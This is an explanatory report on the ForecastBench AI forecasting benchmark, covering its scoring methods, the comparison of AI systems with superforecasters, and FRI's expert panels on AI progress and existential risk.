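# What ForecastBench shows about AI capability and the use of AI forecasts

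## What ForecastBench tests and how it scores forecasts

ForecastBench is a public test of how accurately AI systems predict real events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, launched it in September 2024 and has run it continuously since. Every two weeks FRI releases several hundred questions about future events. AI systems answer each with a probability, and FRI scores the answers as events unfold. The leaderboard also ranks two groups of people: members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The name comes from a contest that the US intelligence research agency IARPA organised. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which recruited thousands of online volunteers, and each year they named the most accurate 2% superforecasters.

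People who work on AI safety and governance might use ForecastBench scores as a signal of general AI capability or to help a government decide whether to consult AI forecasts when it chooses a policy. Both uses depend on what the scores measure.

FRI has three reasons for running the test. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger treat good forecasting as a proxy for general intelligence because it requires several skills, including gathering data, reasoning about causes and handling probabilities. They add that accurate forecasts have practical value, from everyday choices to business planning. The third reason is that future outcomes cannot be in any model's training data.

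A model cannot have memorised the answers to ForecastBench's questions, because the answers are not yet known when it makes its forecasts. Earlier forecasting tests for AI used questions that had already been resolved, but only after the model's stated training cutoff. In *ForecastBench*, the 2024 paper that introduced the benchmark and later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, Karger, Chen and colleagues explain why this works badly. A question about whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023 is a fair test only for a model whose knowledge stops before the end of that year, so each new generation of models makes the question set obsolete. The cutoff dates are also estimates, and later stages of training can add newer facts. Developers also have a financial incentive to get good scores. The link between forecasting and general intelligence is a hypothesis that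 needs separate evidence.

### One round from start to finish

The questions come from nine sources. FRI takes market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people trade on future events or post probabilities. It generates dataset questions by filling in templates with data from five sources: ACLED (a database of political violence and protest), the economic databases FRED and DBnomics, Yahoo! Finance and Wikipedia. Software updates the question bank every night. In 2024 the bank held 6,435 single questions, half of them from ACLED. To keep questions about riots and protests from dominating the test, FRI samples equally from each source and then spreads the selection across topics.

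In the round of 28 September 2025, one market question, from Manifold, was "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" One dataset question, from ACLED, was whether there would be "more 'Riots' in the Philippines for the 30 days before 2025-12-27" than in an average 30-day stretch of the 360 days before the forecast. A forecaster can make a reasonable forecast about the riots by looking up how often such counts rise, while the Mars question requires judgment about an event that has never happened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), this difference may give language models an advantage over people on dataset questions, and market questions are in some ways the better test of human-like skill.

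A round begins ten days before forecasts are due, when the software draws 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. For each question, it records a freeze value, which is the market price or the latest figure in the data series on that day. The ten days give FRI time to survey people when it wants a human comparison. AI teams get only one day, which makes gaming harder. FRI publishes the questions at midnight UTC on the due date, and teams must upload their answers before that day ends (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*).

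Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, covering dates from a week to ten years ahead, so a single round produces results for a decade. All the questions have yes-or-no outcomes, which excludes forecasts of quantities such as next year's growth rate, but FRI planned to add questions about ranges of values in autumn 2026. The original design also included 500 "combination" questions in each round, for which forecasters gave the probability of every combination of outcomes for two events. The current set of 500 has only single questions.

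Scoring runs nightly. When a dataset question reaches one of its dates, the software checks the forecast against the latest figures. Market questions can stay open for years, as the Mars one may, so Karger and colleagues provisionally score an open question against the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. Once the platform settles the question, the real outcome replaces the crowd's estimate.

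A new system enters the main ranking after 50 days, because FRI found that estimating performance reliably takes about that much data. A preliminary leaderboard lists a system once 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually within about ten days. It covers only dataset questions, so it doesn't measure performance on the questions that depend most on judgment.

Since the October 2025 relaunch, FRI has kept two main leaderboards. The baseline leaderboard ranks models without tools, extra training or added software, to isolate improvement in the models themselves. The tournament leaderboard allows any method, including a scaffold, which is software that makes a model search for news, split up the question and combine several forecasts. Baseline models do not see market prices, but FRI's tournament prompts include the freeze value, so a tournament entrant can start from the crowd's estimate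 or copy it, as some models have done.

### From a probability to a place in the ranking

The basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

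Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance, forecasting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 worsens the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

Raw Brier scores are a fair comparison only between forecasters who answered the same questions. A system that joined in 2026 answered different questions from one that joined in 2024, so one may score better only because its questions were easier. FRI corrects for this with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which subtracts an estimate of how hard each question was.

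For market questions, the tournament leaderboard uses the market's own Brier score as the estimate of difficulty. Suppose the market price is 0.7 and a system forecasts 0.8. If the event happens, the system scores 0.04 and the market 0.09, so the adjusted score is the difference, −0.05, and a negative score means the system beat the market. If the event does not happen, the system scores 0.64 and the market 0.49, for an adjusted score of +0.15. Because the possible loss is three times the possible gain, moving away from the price improves the score on average only if the forecaster knows something that traders have missed. Forecasting 0.8 would worsen the adjusted score by an average of 0.01 if the right probability were 0.7, and improve it by the same amount if the right probability were 0.8.

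A forecast that matches the market's price on the due date scores exactly zero. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of FRI's public scoring code, found that the software uses this price rather than the freeze value in the prompts, which is ten days older. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the due-date price was somewhat more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the freeze value. A system that repeats the freeze value should therefore end up slightly behind the market.

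Dataset questions have no market price to subtract, so FRI estimates their difficulty with what statisticians call a two-way fixed effects model. The model treats every score as the sum of two numbers and some noise. One number belongs to the forecaster and stands for skill, the other belongs to the question and stands for difficulty, and the software looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once. A small invented case shows the effect:

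| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.10 | 0.30 | not asked | 0.20 |
| System B | not asked | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The raw averages are equal, but B did better by 0.05 on question 2, the only question both systems answered. Judging by each system's own scores, question 1 was 0.20 easier than question 2, while question 3 was only 0.10 easier than question 2. A therefore had the easier pair, and after the adjustment B is 0.05 ahead.

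Two forecasters can be compared even if they answered none of the same questions, as long as a chain of other forecasters connects them. This assumes that skill stays constant along the chain, which is the method's weak point. A language model's knowledge goes out of date, so FRI removes a model from the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. FRI also tested the adjustment on simulated data in which it knew the true order of the forecasters. Dominus reports that the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that order, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. On the baseline leaderboard, where models do not see prices, FRI also uses the fixed effects model for market questions. FRI told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard.

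FRI averages the scores for each type of question separately and gives the two averages equal weight. Since March 2026 it has published the results on a scale that it calls the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √score)

Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define the scale in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. A forecaster with perfect foresight gets 100, one who always says 50% gets 50, and one who is always completely confident in the wrong answer gets 0. An average score of 0.04 becomes 80. Their worked example converts 0.086 to 70.6, but the formula gives 70.7, presumably because they started from the unrounded score.

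The index is not a percentage of correct answers, although it looks like one. A forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that does not is on the right side of 50% every time but gets an index of 51. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper, but withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026 after readers objected. With a single question, the index would favour a forecaster who rounds every belief to 0 or 1 instead of reporting it as it is. They calculate that this distortion is already very small with ten independent questions, and ForecastBench has hundreds. The conversion to the index also leaves the ranking unchanged, because FRI applies it only after averaging the scores.

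Index values from different dates are not comparable unless someone corrects for changes in a constant used to compute the market index. The index formula takes a square root, and adjusted market scores can be negative, so FRI first adds back the average difficulty of the market questions in the pool. In August 2026 this constant was about 0.077, so a system with an average adjusted score of −0.05 would have had a market index of about 84. The constant changes as more questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' market index fell by 4.7 points, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed.

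### The human baseline of July 2024

The human forecasts used for comparison come from a single exercise in July 2024. FRI drew 200 questions from that round's set, excluding combination questions, and gave them to two groups. For one group, it recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. Each person spent about an hour on 20 random questions, which produced an average of 49 answers per question.

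The 39 superforecasters had nine days, and they too began by working alone on 20 random questions each. About halfway through, FRI moved them into a group stage in which they could read and discuss one another's forecasts and reasons and answer more questions. Each question received at least three superforecaster answers, and about eight on average. The assigned questions alone would have produced only about four answers per question, so roughly half the answers were to questions superforecasters chose to answer beyond their assigned 20.

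FRI scores the median answer for both groups. The superforecaster line on the leaderboard is therefore the median forecast of a small panel that had time to confer, which is harder to beat than a typical superforecaster working alone. The panel also had the market prices. Dominus found freeze values on all the market questions in the human set, and superforecasters referred to them in their written reasons.

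The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has reused the superforecasters' mid-2024 forecasts for every later comparison, including the one behind its July 2026 announcement that AI had probably matched them. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions, while current systems answer entirely different ones. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' services, but FRI concedes the point. It describes its comparison as a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and in July 2026 it announced a new superforecaster round for the autumn.

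How much the time gap distorts the comparison depends on the type of question. On dataset questions, the 2024 panel is compared with a 2026 system through the chain of models that took part in between. On market questions, the comparison assumes that beating the market by a given margin is equally hard on every set of questions. Dominus tested this assumption and found that it fails in general, because the average forecaster does better relative to the market on questions that are harder for the market. The effect almost entirely cancelled out across the superforecasters' particular mix of questions, so correcting for it would improve their adjusted market score by only 0.0006. The small sample may be a bigger problem, because only 57 of the panel's market questions had resolved by August 2026, and those 57 made up half of its overall score.

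## What the scores show about AI capability

In July 2024, when people and models answered the same 200 questions, the best model was far behind the superforecasters and about level with the public. Karger and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.096 for the superforecasters, 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's prompt included the market prices, and no model without them did better than 0.136. Combination questions roughly doubled the gap between the superforecasters and the best model, from 0.026 to 0.054, although the human score used for the second figure is an estimate. Current scores no longer include such questions, so they don't measure a known weakness of the 2024 models.

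By October 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. By extending a straight line through the scores, they projected that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In January 2026 Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and again projected that it would close in November 2026.

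The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had likely matched superforecasters, four months earlier than projected. The top system came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

Parity in this sense means only that the data are not enough to tell whether a system and the superforecasters differ in accuracy. FRI calculated a p-value for each system, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. Researchers usually conclude that there is a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05. A high p-value can mean that the gap is tiny or that there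 is too little data to detect a large one.

The human data on market questions are limited. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval spans more than two years of AI progress at the rate FRI measured for market questions in 2025, which was 0.015 a year. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on these questions was 0.0047, far too small to be reliable. FRI says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

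Early rankings have also reversed. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but Good Judgment found that only one still did in mid-April. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) gives Brier Index scores from about mid-September of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI. No results from the new superforecaster round had appeared by early December.

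### Forecasting and general capability

If forecasting is a good proxy for general intelligence, models that do well on other measures should also forecast well. Karger and colleagues checked this in 2024 and found that models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, tended to have lower (better) Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.68. Models trained with more computation also tended to have lower Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.67.

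Both results rest on small samples. The paper tested 17 models, and the p-value of 0.046 for training computation corresponds to only about nine models. Karger and colleagues used the trend to project how much computation a model would need to match superforecasters, and the top of their 95% interval was nearly 900 times the bottom.

A newer estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one number. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which introduces a forecasting test set in simulated worlds, reports a rank correlation of 0.68 between that index and ForecastBench across 23 models. For comparison, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of AI benchmarks. ForecastBench therefore seems to track general capability about as well as an ordinary benchmark does.

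Even this agreement may be only weak evidence about forecasting in particular. Newer models tend to beat older ones at almost everything, and Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores will correlate for that reason alone when the models span a wide range of release dates. A harder test would be whether, among models released within a few months of each other, the better forecasters are also better at other work. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a test of predictions about simulated worlds with many agents, reports correlations with ForecastBench of 0.86 to 0.93, but from only four or five models.

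*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) offers evidence against a simple link between capability and forecasting accuracy. It compares the forecasts of 29 models from seven developers with the models' scores on Epoch's index, and argues that more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most. Its prompts asked for quantiles, such as the value that a quantity has a 90% chance of staying below, so ForecastBench's yes-or-no questions could miss a failure of this kind.

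### Models and the software around them

The systems at parity search for information and combine several forecasts instead of relying on a single chatbot answer. Cassi's software splits a question into parts, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh the reasoning. If the result differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews it and may adjust it. Bastani and colleagues report that this last step improved the score by nearly 0.01, more than half the gap to superforecasters at the time. xAI did much less, giving its Grok model the question, web search and a programming tool, and averaging eight forecasts.

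Ordinary models score lower, at just over 61 according to Harford, compared with 62.8 for the public. This seems to contradict FRI's statement in 2025 that models had overtaken the public. The most likely explanation is that models had different information in the two comparisons. FRI drew most of its 2025 results from the tournament leaderboard, where FRI's prompts include market prices. Harford describes models "with no special tuning", which fits the baseline leaderboard, where models get no prices or tools.

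Market prices make a large enough difference to explain the reversal. Dominus compared FRI's runs of the same models with and without the prices, and found that including them typically added 15.7 index points on market questions. The models scored 51.5 without the prices, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with them. Since market questions count for half of the total, the prices could add seven or eight points to the overall score. The people in the 2024 exercise also had the prices.

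The score of 62.8 is for the public's median forecast, though Harford calls it the score of an ordinary human forecast. A group's median forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, so a model that scores 61 may still forecast better than a typical person.

Estimates of how much the extra software helps are fairly close. *FutureEval*, Metaculus' overview of its own AI forecasting tournaments, estimates that good scaffolding helps as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models, but says it cannot make a weak model match the leading ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised forecasters and expects them to match top humans by the end of 2026.

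Search accounts for part of the difference. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested models on 287 past questions and found that retrieving information raised their scores by 3.4 Brier Index points on average. Every model trailed the market without retrieval, but the leading systems matched it when they could retrieve information. Karger and colleagues had found in 2024 that giving models recent news did not help, so models may have become better at using search results.

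The advantage of specialised systems seems to be growing. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run standard models with a news search and a simple prompt that has barely changed. One of them won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second in the next quarter. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of them finished in the top ten.

FRI's plan to retire the baseline leaderboard therefore matters to anyone who uses ForecastBench to track models. Dominus, who reported the plan, gives no date or reason for it. One possible reason is that the distinction is becoming hard to maintain. Bastani and colleagues noted in 2025 that more capable models might start looking up prediction markets without being told to.

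Without the baseline leaderboard, outsiders would have trouble telling whether a rise in the top score came from a better model, better search, more forecasts per question or closer attention to market prices. The two leaderboards already showed different rates of improvement on market questions in 2025, with models gaining 0.036 a year on the baseline leaderboard but only 0.015 on the tournament leaderboard, where several of them were copying the market price. FRI could preserve most of the information the baseline leaderboard provides by continuing to run each new model under one fixed set of conditions, whichever leaderboard it appears on.

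### How much systems add to the market price

GPT-4.5 was the clearest case of copying. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it repeated the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Bastani and colleagues disclosed this and said that such scores reveal little about a model's ability. In *Not So Fast*, a reply to the parity announcement, Good Judgment complained that FRI did not mention the problem again in July 2026 and that nobody had examined whether the leading systems forecast independently.

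A month later Dominus tested whether each of 527 entries had beaten the market price. Of these, 442 did clearly worse, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because, with so many entries, a few will look better than the market by luck. Dominus counts 90 entries that might be no better or worse than the market, and calculates that about two of them would look better by chance alone. Before the correction, two entries did look better: one of Cassi's systems and the superforecasters.

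Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve separate tests because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Tested alone, Cassi has a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters have one of 0.017. The argument is weaker for Cassi because FRI had singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions.

The test is also stricter than Dominus sometimes suggests. The article says that no entry demonstrably beat the price "it was shown", but the scoring uses the more accurate due-date price. An entry could improve on the price in its prompt and still fail. The stricter standard is reasonable for systems that can search the web, because they can look up the current price.

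Copying the market price therefore explains many respectable scores, but probably not the best one. A system that only repeated the price would at best tie with the market, and Cassi's average was 0.022 better. Because Cassi's software consults the price, the result is evidence that the system can improve on a crowd's forecast, but not that it could do as well without one. The margin over the market is a better measure of progress than the published index, because a system can raise its index score by using what traders already knew.

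### People and AI on the same questions

Good Judgment objects to the age of the human forecasts, and also that the superforecasters did not work in teams, which research on superforecasting shows do better. The second objection is partly wrong, because the 2024 exercise included a group stage, but Good Judgment is right that its clients get more than this. A basic order has at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average for FRI's panel, along with regular updates and reviewers who challenge the reasoning. An AI system that matches FRI's panel may therefore still fall short of the best forecasts people can make.

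Good Judgment also argues that developers now know what the dataset questions look like and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024. A new human round will remove the two-year gap, but developers will keep this advantage unless FRI also changes the questions. FRI has announced updated dataset questions for the same autumn.

FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series, avoids the time gap. Bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same months, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, both groups answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not earn a bot a place on the team. It then compared the two teams' combined forecasts. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative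 score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

For a year the bots made no visible progress against the professionals, but most of the gap closed between mid-2025 and early 2026. Good Judgment's July 2026 claim that Metaculus's professionals led "by a large margin" was true of the 2025 results but not of the two seasons since.

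These results support FRI's claim of near-parity, though the same caution about small samples applies. The 95% interval in spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals might have had a real lead of almost five points, and Metaculus warns readers not to call the result a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer difference of 0.26. Together, these figures imply an uncertainty of roughly six points in either direction, so the summer result is closer to zero than the spring one but less precise.

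Individual professionals still rank highest, but fewer of them now outscore every bot. Nine of the ten did in spring, and four did in summer. The professionals also did better on 64% of the shared questions in spring, but the bots often won by larger margins. The bots trailed on yes-or-no questions and led on numerical ones, though there were only 21 numerical questions. All of these questions resolved within months, so they don't test forecasts for years ahead.

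Some forecasters now rate AI more highly than they used to. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), Robert de Neufville judged language models close to matching the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He noted that AI held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest that was still running. He works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.

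### Use by safety and governance bodies

Organisations that monitor AI progress can best use ForecastBench as a check on other benchmarks. If forecasting scores rise along with scores on ordinary tests, leaked answers cannot fully explain the improvement. Epoch AI includes ForecastBench in its public collection of capability benchmarks and lists the benchmark's freedom from contamination as a strength.

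The scores are less suited to setting thresholds for rules, such as one that tightens safeguards once AI matches superforecasters. FRI's projected date for parity had an interval of about two years, and the July 2026 announcement relied on a comparison that could not distinguish parity from a modest gap. A main ranking also takes 50 days, by which time the developer may have released a newer model. Forecasting scores do not measure the abilities such rules usually target, such as skill in cyberattacks or biology.

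FRI's announcements name xAI and Google DeepMind as entrants but do not mention any company safety framework or government evaluator that uses the scores. An evaluator using them would need to look at both kinds of system, because ordinary models' scores understate what a developer or well-funded user could already achieve with the same models. The gap is roughly six to nine months if Alexander's and Metaculus's estimates are right.

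## What FRI's expert panels show about forecasting AI progress and risk

ForecastBench began in 2024, so its results cover forecasts of at most about two years. People who work on AI safety often need longer-range forecasts, for example of how capable AI will be in 2030 or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe this century. FRI has put questions like these to experts and superforecasters in two projects, and the first outcomes are now known.

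### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. An overview that FRI wrote with Rose Hadshar swaps these two numbers, but its tables include answers from 88 superforecasters, more than the 80 it says took part.

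In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), FRI's research director describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, FRI combined superforecaster teams with expert teams. In the fourth, each mixed team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasoning over the course of the tournament.

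FRI counts 172 questions in the tournament. Every participant forecast the main risks to humanity and answered a random selection of shorter-run questions on topics such as AI progress. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. FRI also gave prizes for good explanations.

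A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The median estimates of the risk from AI were:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
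| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Even so, when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap, although participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be surprising if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated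 how worried the others were.

The format may also have contributed. In the discussion below FRI's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. The 3% median for extinction may therefore be higher than a representative group of AI researchers would have given.

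### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The largest surprises were about AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

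| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How badly these figures reflect on the forecasters depends on how closely the four results were linked. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they were not independent, because better language models helped with all of them. With the closest possible link, the chance of all four would equal the lowest single probability, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. So bad luck could perhaps explain the experts'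 record on AI, but it is a poor explanation for the superforecasters'.

Both groups expected far more progress than occurred in making hydrogen from renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so neither was pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

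Two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual participants. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have beaten the no-change method, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

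### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The early results did not show whose estimates of existential risk deserved more trust, which FRI had hoped to learn. FRI found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. The risk estimates of the most accurate quarter of participants were not distinctive either.

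A good ForecastBench score is therefore only limited evidence that someone's estimate of existential risk is accurate. The score measures accuracy on short-run questions, which in the XPT did not help to identify who was right about the long run. If two forecasters, whether AI systems or people, put the chance of extinction at 0.4% and 3%, a better score is not in itself a reason to trust one estimate over the other.

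One reason is that people who disagree about the distant future often expect the same things in the near future. The XPT participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on the shorter-run questions, so the outcomes could not support one side over the other. In a smaller project, FRI then brought together 22 people with opposing views to look for better questions, which would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

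The search mostly failed. Karger says the two sides began about 25 percentage points apart, and the best question would close only about one point of that gap on average. The participants had each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and, in his view, understood one another's arguments. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The worried group put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

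The scoring rule also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 0.38% chance, another gives it 3%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores are about 0.00001 and 0.0009. The difference is less than 0.001, or about three weeks of the best models' progress on ForecastBench at the 2025 rate. To show which forecaster was better at judging rare events, a benchmark would need a great many questions about them, and some of those events would have to happen.

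People's estimates of such small probabilities are also unstable. When FRI surveyed the public, people who estimated extinction risk as odds gave figures about a million times lower than those who used percentages. An FRI employee said the size of this effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be weaker among experts and superforecasters.

The lack of correlation between accuracy and views of the risks is not conclusive. It comes from 38 questions, and the participants may have been too similar in skill for a modest relationship to show. FRI also measured it in people, so it is only indirect evidence about AI systems. FRI can run a better test in 2030, when the next set of XPT questions resolves, by checking whether accuracy over eight years correlates with a particular view of the risks.

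Participants with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth by this measure, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five experts were in that group. Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. An AI system could probably learn to predict forecasters' answers without knowing more than they do about the risk itself.

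Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but the XPT's closing survey suggests that expecting faster progress would not by itself close the gap between their risk estimates and the experts'. The survey asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, leaving a sixfold difference.

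### The expert panel and its ForecastBench forecast

FRI's second project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in June 2025 and plans to run for three years. It aims to give the debate about AI precise, policy-relevant predictions and to find out over time which panelists predict best. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), FRI's white paper on the project, reports 339 experts, including AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. FRI describes the surveys as monthly, although the eighth closed eleven months after the launch. In the first three, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

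In its fifth survey, published in February 2026, FRI asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. All three dates are later than late 2026, when the trend line that Bastani and colleagues drew in October 2025 reached the superforecasters' score, and later than FRI's announcement of likely parity in July 2026.

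But the trend line and the announcement were about matching the superforecasters, while the survey question was about beating them. On market questions, the uncertainty in the human score equals about a year of AI progress in either direction. A system that matched the superforecasters in mid-2026 would therefore need until about mid-2027 to build a lead that the present data could confirm. By that standard, the superforecasters' answer of 2028 was reasonable, and the experts' and the public's answers were probably too late. If any better score is enough, all three groups' answers were too late, because 17 submissions already ranked above the superforecasters in July.

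Many panelists doubted that the milestone would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes their reasons from FRI's full report and criticizes FRI's shorter post for calling superforecasters the "most bullish" group without explaining those reasons. Some panelists objected to the 2024 human baseline. Others argued that AI has an advantage on questions about weather, sport and finance because it has better access to data, but does worse on geopolitics, where data are scarce. One panelist noted that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the mark by chance.

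That last objection is strong if a single better score counts as a win and much weaker if a system must keep its lead over several months of new questions. One superforecaster disagreed that an early win was likely and expected the last part of the gap to be "brutally hard" for AI to close.

### Whether AI progress is unusually hard to predict

Several of LEAP's forecasts about AI quickly went out of date. In the fourth survey, at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems called LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that this score meant only five correct answers out of 15, and that earlier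 models had already solved three of the 15 between them.

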